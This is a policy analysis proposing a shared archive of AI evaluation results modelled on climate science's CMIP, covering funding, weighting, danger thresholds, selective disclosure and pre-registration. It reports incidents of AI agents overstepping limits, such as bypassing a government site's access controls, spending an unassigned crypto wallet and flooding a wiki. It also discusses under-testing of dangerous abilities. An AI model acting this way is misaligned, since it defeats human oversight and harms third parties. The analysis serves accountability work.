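CMIP became central to climate science before it got a permanent office in 2020. It still lacks structural funding, meaning operating money that does not depend on temporary grants. Scientists organised it alongside their other work, and many separately funded groups built its software.

This has caused practical problems. Durack and colleagues write that the developers of the data network did not expect anyone to pay for a fully operational service. For CMIP5, a European project built a system for documenting the models, but the system was late and hard to use, and its maintainers had to enter much of the information themselves afterwards. The replacement for CMIP6 was also late. Dunne and colleagues write that neither individual centres nor national and international bodies yet have the infrastructure for a more sustained service.

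An AI archive would have less room for delay than CMIP's, since a model may be obsolete before a late system is ready. As a rough illustration, 20 staff at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year. Ten developers could each pay $500,000, far less than the $4 million to $10 million that a company with three models might spend on running the core every week. Because the sum is fairly small, raising it should be easier than agreeing on who controls the archive.

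An academic coalition is the cheapest host, and the one behind *Every Eval Ever* already has a schema, software and a working repository. It also has no models to sell. *Every Eval Ever* describes evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs and no single organisation has enough reason to build. But volunteers are poorly placed to guard hazardous transcripts, and a coalition cannot make a company submit anything.

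Public institutes such as UK AISI can protect sensitive material and already test unreleased models. But they depend on their governments. A new minister could cut the budget or object to a result about a national champion, and developers in other countries might refuse to take part.

An industry body would have money and direct access to the models, but its members would be running the archive that held their own worst results. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists promoting standards and independent evaluations among its original goals, but three years later the members still mostly report results in their own ways.

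### The proposed standards authority

Three of those companies are now planning something more ambitious. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led body to examine frontier models before release. It could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). His model was FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Companies would pay for the new body and the US government would oversee it (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026). Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a regulator.

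Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised the president against the idea.

The companies carried on without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by the end of the year or early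 in 2027. As of early December, they had apparently not announced a launch.

According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Membership was also undecided. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors.

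The reported tasks do not include a shared archive, although common testing standards would make one much easier to build. Stan notes that nobody has said what enforcement powers the authority would have. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argues that outside testing cannot change companies' behaviour by itself. In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, she says other things are needed too, including measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks and an obligation to fix faults. An archive would help with the first two.

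The best arrangement would probably have an academic coalition run the public catalogue and the schema, and public institutes hold the closed material. The industry authority, if it is created, could collect the money and make submission a condition of membership. Developers should pay several years in advance, so that a company could not threaten to stop paying when a bad result was due. They should have no vote on whether an individual record appears.

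### Models that share ancestors

Once the archive has results from 50 models, people will want to draw general conclusions from them. Climate scientists have learned to do this carefully because their models are often related. For example, NorESM2 and CESM2 use almost the same atmosphere model. If both simulate too little rain in the same place, the errors may come from a single mistake in that shared component.

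The effect can be large. Suppose *n* estimates have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only two.

AI models can be related in many ways. Developers train on much of the same web text, and some start from another company's open-weight model or train on another model's answers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are an extreme case because their weights are identical.

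An AI score is a different kind of evidence from a climate projection. Climate scientists use their models to learn about the planet, so agreement between related models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. An AI test measures the model itself. If two closely related models both attack computer systems without permission, both results are correct and both matter to people who use the models.

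Dependence between AI models becomes a problem when people use them as instruments or draw conclusions about models in general. Judge models are the clearest example. If ten of them rate how serious a piece of misbehaviour is and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all ten is slightly less precise than the average of two judges with uncorrelated errors. Correlated errors also make agreement between models a weaker check on an answer key.

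General conclusions from the pooled results can be skewed because some developers submit many more models than others. Suppose one company enters eight versions of a model that misbehaves in 2% of cases, and seven other companies each enter one model that misbehaves in 10%. The average over the 15 models is 5.7%, but if each company counts once, it is 9%. A company whose model rarely misbehaves could therefore make the industry look safer by submitting more versions of it.

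The individual results in the archive would help analysts detect relationships between models that developers had not disclosed. Suppose two models each fail 40 of 400 items. If their failures were unrelated, they would share about four. If they share 25, the models might have a common ancestor, or those items might be hard for every model or have faulty answer keys. Wrong answers that match word for word are better evidence of a common ancestor.

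### Which models should count most

In the simplest kind of pooling, every climate model has one vote. That gives a poor model as much influence as a good one, and a family of near-copies more influence than a model that one centre built alone. In 2017 the climate scientist Reto Knutti and his colleagues proposed a scheme that deals with both problems. Model *i* gets a weight proportional to

exp(−(*D*ᵢ/*σ*_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/*σ*_S)²)),

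where *D*ᵢ is the model's distance from observations, *S*ᵢⱼ is its distance from another model *j*, and the sum covers all the other models. The two *σ* values, which the analyst chooses, determine how quickly the weights respond to those distances. A model that matches the past badly has a large *D*ᵢ and so a small weight. If a model has one exact copy and resembles no others, the bottom of the fraction is 2, and the two copies share one vote.

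The bottom half of the formula would work for AI, with shared mistakes as the measure of distance. The top half usually would not, because it gives more weight to models that perform well. Organisers could use it for judge models, weighting them by how often they agree with human reviewers. But in an estimate of how often AI models misbehave, it would give the least weight to the models that misbehave most.

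The right weights depend on what the reader wants to know. To assess how a typical company is doing, an analyst should count each company once. To estimate what a typical user encounters, the analyst should weight models by usage, which requires figures that developers rarely publish. A government worried about biological weapons should mostly ignore averages, because someone seeking dangerous help can choose the most permissive model available.

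### How weights reverse a ranking

People will also want to combine the five core tests into a single score for each model. The scores below are invented. Higher is always better, so the attack rates of 9% and 7% from the earlier example appear as 91% and 93%, the share of attempts without an attack.

| Test | Alder | Birch | Equal weights | Behaviour counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks solved | 66 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
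| Impossible tasks without an attack | 91 | 93 | 1 | 2 |
| Goals withheld after 100 jailbreak attempts | 40 | 61 | 1 | 2 |
| Factual questions correct | 58 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Replayed tasks without serious misbehaviour | 97 | 98 | 1 | 2 |
| **Alder's average** | | | **70.4** | 72.5 |
| **Birch's average** | | | 69.2 | **74.8** |

With equal weights, Alder leads by 1.2 points. If the three behaviour tests count double, Birch leads by about 2.3. Both weightings are reasonable, so a company could defend whichever favoured its own model. Either lead could also be due to chance, since the standard errors are roughly 1.7 and 1.9 points.

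The archive could show the weighting at which the order changes, which is more informative than either ranking. Alder is better by an average of 15 points on the two ability tests, and Birch by an average of 8 on the three behaviour tests. If ability has a weight of *w* and behaviour 1 − *w*, the scores are equal when 15*w* = 8(1 − *w*), which gives *w* ≈ 0.35. A buyer who puts more than about 35% of the weight on ability should therefore prefer Alder, and one who puts less should prefer Birch.

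Equal weights also give some tests more influence than others. The jailbreak test separates the two models by 21 points and the replay by only one, so the jailbreak test affects the outcome far more. Yet the one-point gap means that Alder misbehaves in 3% of ordinary tasks and Birch in 2%, so Alder misbehaves 50% more often. Statisticians sometimes divide each gap by the typical spread between models on that test. If the spreads were 12, 2, 20, 10 and 0.5 points, in the order of the table, Birch would come out ahead with all five tests still weighted equally. However, this method magnifies small differences that may be due to chance.

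The archive should therefore publish the five results side by side, without an overall ranking. It could still list one model as better than another when it was at least as good on every test, but this would be rare. If two models were equally likely to win each test, and the tests were unrelated, one of them would win all five only one time in 16. Newspapers and companies would make their own rankings anyway. A page where readers could set the weights themselves would at least let them see how much those rankings depended on the choice of weights.

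### Distance from a danger threshold

A ranking also only compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them is dangerous. For tests of dangerous abilities, readers need to know how far each model is from the level at which people should worry.

Suppose the organisers decide in advance that a score of 50% on a set of hacking tasks is worrying. A model scores 38%, with a standard error of 3 points, which looks comfortably below the line. But a cautious reader should subtract two further amounts from the gap. One is the margin for chance, 1.96 standard errors or about 6 points. The other is an allowance for what better prompts, tools or a larger budget might add. If the runs at ten times the normal budget suggest 10 points, the remaining margin is

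50 − 38 − 6 − 10 = −4 points.

A negative margin means only that the test cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The archive should show all four numbers, because people will disagree most about the allowance. A company that spent only a few hours trying to get the best performance from its model should have to use a larger allowance.

Human results can make the scale easier to understand. If beginners score 20% on the same tasks and experts score 60%, a model that scores 38% is 45% of the way from beginner to expert. This figure means more to a minister than a raw score, and it carries over better to a new set of tasks. It can also mislead, because a model below expert level may be more dangerous than an expert if anyone can run a thousand copies of it overnight.

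Developers have their own thresholds, such as the "Critical" level on OpenAI's scale of hacking ability, but one company's levels may not match another's. The archive could show each result against both the developer's published threshold and a common one. If a company later raised its threshold, the archive would show the result's margin under both the old and new thresholds.

Even a comfortable margin below a threshold may disappear with the next model. OpenAI's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose by more than 20 points between one model and its successor. If scores on a hacking test rose as fast, a model 12 points below the threshold could be followed by one well above it.

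## Whether developers will submit results that make them look bad

An AI archive would depend on companies sending in their bad results as well as their good ones. Climate centres have done this for decades, including when their models produced results that most scientists found hard to believe.

### The "hot models" of CMIP6

Many CMIP6 models had an unexpectedly high climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide). According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of them had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in CMIP5. Other evidence pointed to less warming. A 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues combined temperature records, traces of ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and found a 66% chance that the true sensitivity lay between 2.6°C and 4.1°C. Researchers also found that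 the hottest models reproduced past temperatures poorly.

The results stayed in the archive, and the IPCC changed how it used them. In earlier reports it had mostly averaged the models, counting each one equally. For its sixth assessment it drew on the other evidence to narrow the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C. Its warming projections combined three studies that weighted models by how well they matched observed temperatures with a much simpler model tuned to the best estimate of sensitivity. By 2100 these projections are 0.2–0.7°C cooler than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the emissions scenario.

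Scientists then disagreed about how others should use the hot models. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in Nature, urged other researchers to follow the IPCC and weight models by how well they reproduce other evidence. In Carbon Brief, the same researchers suggested that studies of likely outcomes could simply drop models that warm too fast or too slowly, which would remove about 40% of the models. They wanted to keep the hottest ones for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* favours giving hot models less weight without rejecting any. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) also defends the high-sensitivity simulations, as a way to explore what would happen if the planet turned out to be that sensitive. Dunne and colleagues add that many of these models do very well on other measures,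 so low sensitivity is not necessarily a sign of quality.

This argument would have been impossible if the centres had withheld their results. It also helped that CMIP accepts strange results into its archive and leaves analysts to decide later how much to trust them.

But the precedent is weaker than it looks. When the centres ran their models, the range was wider and nobody could be sure that 5°C was wrong, so a high figure was more a surprising finding than an admission of failure. A centre can also lower its model's sensitivity before submitting, as the makers of the German model MPI-ESM1.2 did. No centre could take part and hide its model's sensitivity, because scientists estimate it from a compulsory simulation in which carbon dioxide abruptly quadruples.

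### Why climate centres submit anyway

Participation in the climate comparisons has been almost universal from the start. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) reports that 31 groups, nearly the whole field of atmospheric modelling, had joined AMIP by 1995. When centres have held back, the reason seems to have been the amount of work involved. CMIP2+, an extension that required many more variables, collected only 12 complete sets of output.

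One reason climate modelling groups take part is probably that governments pay for most climate models, and a public laboratory would find it hard to justify keeping the output to itself. Government agencies in the United States, Britain, France and Australia, as well as the European Union, were among the funders of the work by Dunne and colleagues. Climate researchers had also come to expect open data by the early 2000s, according to Durack and colleagues.

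Centres also get scientific credit, although much of it goes to the people who analyse the output. An odd result can even help a scientist's career, since an explanation of why a model warms so much can be published as a paper. A company gains much less from explaining why its chatbot gives deceptive answers.

Four of the seven figures in the summary for policymakers of the IPCC's fourth assessment used CMIP results. A modelling centre that stayed out of CMIP would be missing from the evidence that governments read, and might have trouble explaining its absence to the government that funds it.

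AI companies lack most of these reasons. Their money comes from investors and customers, their researchers need permission to publish, and no assessment of AI puts comparable pressure on them. Like climate centres, they do want to know how their own models compare with others, but they can learn much of this privately by running the tests on their own models and on rivals' public ones.

### Low capability and high hazard

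Companies have different reasons to fear different kinds of bad result.

| Bad result | Who is likely to react | Temptation when testing |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability at useful work | Customers | Try very hard |
| High ability at dangerous work | Regulators, and the company's own safety staff | Stop early |
| Frequent misbehaviour | Both | Use easy situations, or ones the model recognises as tests |

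A low score on a programming test reduces sales, so a company has good reason to improve its prompts and tools until the score stops rising. A high score on a hacking test, however, can mean more work before release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' safety frameworks set thresholds, and a company whose model crosses one has to add protections, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That may delay the release.

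A company can avoid reporting a bad result without lying. In the earlier example, a model scored 38% on hacking tasks against a threshold of 50%. If a month of work on better tools would raise the score to 55%, testers who skip that work can truthfully report a score below the threshold. Readers who assume that every company tries for high scores would then badly underestimate the risk.

A high hacking score can also help a developer sell its model, because customers who defend computer networks may want one that is good at finding flaws. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level, which shows that a company will sometimes publish an alarming result about a model it wants to sell.

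In other cases the company can avoid giving a clear answer. In July, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models involved in the Hugging Face incident had met the "critical" standard. One expert thought they plainly had, because they had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report. The standard requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and people could easily disagree about what that means.

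### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument for expecting companies to publish even mediocre results. If customers know that a company has a result and is withholding it, they will assume the result is bad, so all but the worst companies do better by publishing.

Suppose every model has a quality between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. Each company knows its own model's quality and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Customers value a silent company's model at the average quality of all the silent companies' models.

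If every company stays silent, that average is 50. A company with a quality of 80 would do better by publishing, as would every other company above 50, so they all publish. The average of those still silent falls to 25, and companies between 25 and 50 now want to publish as well. This continues until only a company with a quality of zero has no reason to publish.

Publishing may also take staff time, require legal advice or reveal secrets that help a rival. Suppose a company considers these drawbacks as bad as losing 15 points of quality. It then publishes only if its quality is more than 15 points above the average of the companies that don't publish.

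| Step | Silent if publishing is free | Their average | Silent if publishing costs 15 | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Everybody | 50 | Everybody | 50 |
| 1 | Below 50 | 25 | Below 65 | 32.5 |
| 2 | Below 25 | 12.5 | Below 47.5 | 23.8 |
| 3 | Below 12.5 | 6.3 | Below 38.8 | 19.4 |
| End | Nobody above 0 | 0 | Below 30 | 15 |

With the cost, the process stops at the quality *t* where a company gains nothing by publishing:

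*t* − 15 = *t*/2, so *t* = 30.

Developers below 30 don't publish, and customers value them all at 15. In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost of publishing, so at a cost of 50 nobody would publish. An archive that reduced the cost of submitting would therefore get more of the poor results it would otherwise miss.

### Where the argument fails for AI

The argument depends most on customers knowing that a company has a result to hide. With AI they usually don't, because a missing score may mean either that the company ran the test and disliked the result or that it never ran the test.

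Suppose that a share *u* of companies have not run the test, that their models are no better or worse than the others, and that publishing is free. The silent group now contains two kinds of company: the untested ones, whose average quality is 50, and those that tested and scored below some cut-off *t*, whose average is *t*/2. A company exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing, so *t* must equal the average of the whole silent group:

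*t* = [50*u* + (1 − *u*)(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [*u* + (1 − *u*)(*t*/100)]

The solution is

*t* = 100√*u*/(1 + √*u*).

If a quarter of companies have not run the test, any company that scored below 33 can withhold its result and pass for one of them. The cut-off is still 24 if only one company in ten has not run the test, and 9 if one in a hundred has not. Even a little doubt about who has tested therefore lets companies withhold many bad results. It also gives them a reason not to look for problems, because a company that has never run a test can truthfully say it has nothing to report.

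The argument also assumes that companies can prove what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Outside evaluators can check some of these claims, but they often have limited access, little information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Published results also often omit the settings readers need to interpret them. If readers cannot tell a thorough test from a weak one, a company with a good result gains less by publishing it, and a silent company looks less suspicious.

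Dangerous abilities raise another difficulty, because they mostly harm people who are not customers. A firm that wants help with its accounts has little reason to pay less for a model that might help a stranger attack a hospital, so it would not punish a developer for leaving out its hacking results, even if the omission looked suspicious. Only governments, insurers or unusually public-spirited customers would punish it.

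Finally, many readers never notice missing results. Few customers would have checked which blanks in OpenAI's launch table for Astra mattered. The economic argument works best when everybody expects the same few numbers, and a compulsory core battery would create that expectation.

### Picking the best of several scores

A company may also publish a result without disclosing its other attempts. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores.

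*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, which covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used contests collected from the live site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models competing under false names. It found 27 from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4 was released, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 if a separate leaderboard for images is included. A company could test many variants in private, release the one that did best, and never reveal the other scores.

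To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper reports the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

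LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It adds that the testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

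LMArena is right about the overlap, but this doesn't answer the objection. The scores of two identical models should differ only by chance, and a company that can choose between them can keep the higher one. The point about new votes is stronger, because votes cast after the choice are not affected by it, so the lucky part of the score gradually disappears. A fixed test in an AI archive would get no new votes, and a lucky score would stay until somebody ran the test again.

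The organisers first replied that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. This disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, because it did not address the problem of companies choosing the best of dozens of entries. LMArena later said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as their paper acknowledges.

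The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an ordinary test. Suppose a company has ten variants of a model, all able to solve 60% of the tasks of a certain kind, and gives each variant its own random sample of 400 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4/400) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about

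1.54 × 2.4 ≈ 3.7 points

too high. The company would report nearly 64% for a model that deserves 60%. With two variants the bias is about 1.4 points, and with 27 it is about 4.8. The first few extra attempts therefore do most of the damage.

A bias of 3.7 points is enough to change many rankings. Suppose one model is truly 2 points better than another. If each developer runs the test once, the weaker model has about a 28% chance of scoring higher. If the weaker model's developer reports the best of ten runs while the other still runs the test once, that chance rises to about 73%.

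In practice variants differ in quality as well as luck, so choosing the highest scorer is partly legitimate. Suppose the variants' true abilities have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Adding the 2.4 points from luck gives the observed scores a standard deviation of √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3 points, and the winner will appear to be about 4.6 points above average. About 1.7 points of that lead, or 36%, is real. When somebody tests the winner again, its score will typically fall by 3 points, even if the company did nothing dishonest apart from not mentioning the other nine variants.

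On tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score looks better, a company can also report only its lowest run. The lowest of ten runs will be about 3.7 points too low on average, which could bring a model with a true score of 52% under a threshold of 50%.

### Unflattering results that companies have published

Companies have sometimes been surprisingly open. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its factual accuracy tests. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, but judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models.

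Rivals make good testers because they have a reason to look hard for faults. But each company used its own tests, so readers could not compare the two sets of results. The models were also already on sale, so outsiders could have found many of the same problems. The exercise shows that competitors can agree to publish criticism of each other, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so for an unreleased model.

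**OpenAI's incident reports.** OpenAI went further in 2026, but only after outsiders had embarrassed it. On 4 September, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and said it would publish rules for reporting such events. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

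OpenAI's first reports under the new rules came out less than two weeks later and covered six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October its public list had 19 cases.

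Some of the details are damaging. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. OpenAI also revealed that its automated grader had marked some of the agent's responses as correct, so training may have rewarded the behaviour. In another case, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it.

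The four newest cases all date from June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. An honest report in July would have left those three out. This is a reason for an archive to record how companies looked for such cases as well as what they found.

OpenAI may also have had little choice about some of these reports. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, and any of them could have told the press. Still, the law apparently did not require it to publish. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover the events. The Next Web reports that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious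 harm, but that the wiki episode fits neither category well.

Unlike a test result, a list of incidents doesn't include the number of tasks the agents attempted, so nobody can calculate a rate. A company that publishes 19 cases may therefore look worse than one that didn't search for any. If customers draw that conclusion, other companies will disclose less. A core test avoids this problem because every developer reports the same measurement.

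AIMIP, which compares machine-learning climate models, is the nearest thing to a working CMIP for commercial AI. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), groups could train their models only on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2014, so the last ten years of the simulation tested them on unseen data. Groups ran each model five times and submitted the output in CMIP's format. Six groups entered eight models, including two from Google Research and one from NVIDIA.

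Most of the models beat a conventional climate model at reproducing the average climate, but several underestimated the warming trend. In a harder experiment, the groups raised the temperature of the whole ocean surface by 2°C or 4°C. A physical model predicts that the land will then warm more than the sea. Models from NVIDIA, the University of Maryland and Ai2 predicted that the land would cool, which Henn and colleagues call implausible. Ai2 led the project, and its own model was among the worst at both reproducing the warming trend and predicting the effects of a warmer ocean.

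The participants were open about smaller faults too. One model, built by the University of Washington and NVIDIA, was trained on 18 months of the decade meant to be kept out of training, and the paper warns that this may have improved the model's results. Google's team reported a bug in one of its training programs. The full dataset is public.

AIMIP is good evidence that company researchers will publish failures under their own names, but the circumstances were easier than they would be for chatbots. Organisers expected participants to release their models' weights, so anyone could have repeated the tests and found the faults. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) also presents the whole field as young, so a failure looks like a problem for everyone to solve. Every group in the comparison had chosen to join, so the results don't show whether companies that stayed out would publish their failures.

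### How companies respond to outside findings

Companies may worry less about bad results if they think little will happen afterwards. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence of what developers had done about problems that outsiders found. It covered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. These contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of those, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

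Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company announced a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and said that the outside finding had prompted it.

Under this strict definition, the study would record no response if a company fixed a fault quietly, or fixed it and mentioned only its own tests. The 86% is therefore the share of faults that companies did not publicly answer for, and the share they left unfixed could be much lower.

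Governments did little with the findings either. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, with binding action in only one case. Companies may therefore have less reason than they suppose to stay silent for fear of regulation, at least for now. If governments did start to act on bad results, the archive would become more useful, but companies would have more to lose by submitting to it.

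Repeated core tests would at least show which faults companies had fixed. If a developer's next model did as badly as the last one on the same test, readers would know the problem remained, whatever the company had announced.

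## Rules that make withholding visible or costly

A developer can hide a bad result cheaply if outsiders don't know that it ran the test, or if silence costs it less than publishing would. Rules can change both. In the earlier example with a quality scale from 0 to 100, publishing cost a company the equivalent of 15 points, and every company below 30 stayed silent. Suppose silence has a price too, such as a lost government contract worth *p* points. At the cut-off *t*, a company does equally well either way:

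*t* − 15 = *t*/2 − *p*, so *t* = 2(15 − *p*).

A penalty worth 10 points lowers the cut-off from 30 to 10, and one worth 15 removes it.

### The whole core or nothing

An AI archive could copy CMIP6's entry requirement and show a developer's scores only after the developer had submitted all five core results. A company could then not have its programming score shown while withholding its result on the impossible hacking tasks.

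The requirement would also make a single bad result less embarrassing, because most developers would probably have one. If there are five independent tests and each has a one-in-five chance of going badly, about 67% of developers will have at least one bad result.

A company can still evade the rule by staying out of the archive. Suppose a place in the archive is worth 10 points to a company and each bad result subtracts 4. The company will join if it has two bad results, for a net gain of 2, but not if it has three. Companies therefore need a reason to want to be in the archive, which CMIP already provides and an AI archive would have to create. A company could also enter its best-behaved model and leave out the others it sells, which is another reason to require a full run for every configuration it releases.

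### Registering runs before they start

To register a run, a developer would file the hash of the model's weights, the edition of the test and the number of attempts it planned. The archive would publish the entry with a deadline for the result, so anyone could see if it was missing. Registration would also prevent a developer from openly running the test ten times and submitting the best score, or changing the scoring rule after seeing the answers.

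Medicine has tried such rules on a large scale. A 1997 US law required researchers to register some clinical trials, but many did not. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials, and gave trials already under way until September 2005 to register. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose 73% over those months, from 13,153 to 22,714.

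Registration may have changed the results as well. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart and circulatory disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance. Standard treatment had also improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

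Researchers found ways around the rule. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked 323 published trials. Only 147 were adequately registered, and another 45 were registered after they had ended. Of the 147, 46 reported a different main outcome from the one registered, so editors evidently did not always check the register.

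A registered trial can also end without anyone publishing the results. Since 2007, American law has required many sponsors to post a summary of results, normally within a year of collecting the main data, and has allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day for failing to do so. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 clarified who had to report.

| Trials | Number | Reported on time | Reported at all by the study's end |
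|---|---|---|---|
| Ended 2008–2012 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| Due by September 2019 under the 2017 regulation | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |

The first row comes from *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015), and the second from *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020). The two groups are not strictly comparable, and some of the earlier sponsors had a lawful reason to delay. Even so, reporting seems to have improved a lot after the rules became clearer and a public website began naming late sponsors. DeVito and colleagues found no further improvement after July 2018, and more than a third of the trials still had no results posted. The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, had fined nobody, and it did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance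 until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed.

Companies complied better than universities, perhaps because they have staff for this work and need the same regulator to approve their drugs. AI companies would have the staff, but in most cases no regulator has to approve their models.

A drug trial is also hard to hide, since it takes months or years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients. An AI test takes hours on the developer's own computers, so the developer could see the score before registering and nobody outside would know.

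Organisers can prevent most of this by handing over each quarter's new test items only after registration. The developer could still use practice items to choose among several variants of its model, but the part of the winner's score that came from luck, about 3 of the 4.6 points in the earlier example, would not carry over to the new items.

Once the developer has the items, however, it can rerun them before the deadline. American medical laboratories could do the same with the samples that outside bodies send to check their accuracy. Federal rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments require laboratories to test each sample as many times as they would a patient's, and forbid them to compare answers with other laboratories before the deadline. The rules rely on signed statements and inspections.

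For AI, an independent body could repeat some of the runs on new tasks. One repeat would prove little, because two runs of a 400-task test often differ by chance by as much as the 3.7 points a developer can gain by secretly submitting the best of ten runs. If a developer did this for six submissions and the body repeated all six, the average gap between the submitted and repeated scores would have roughly an 80% chance of being statistically significant.

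### Publishing the blanks

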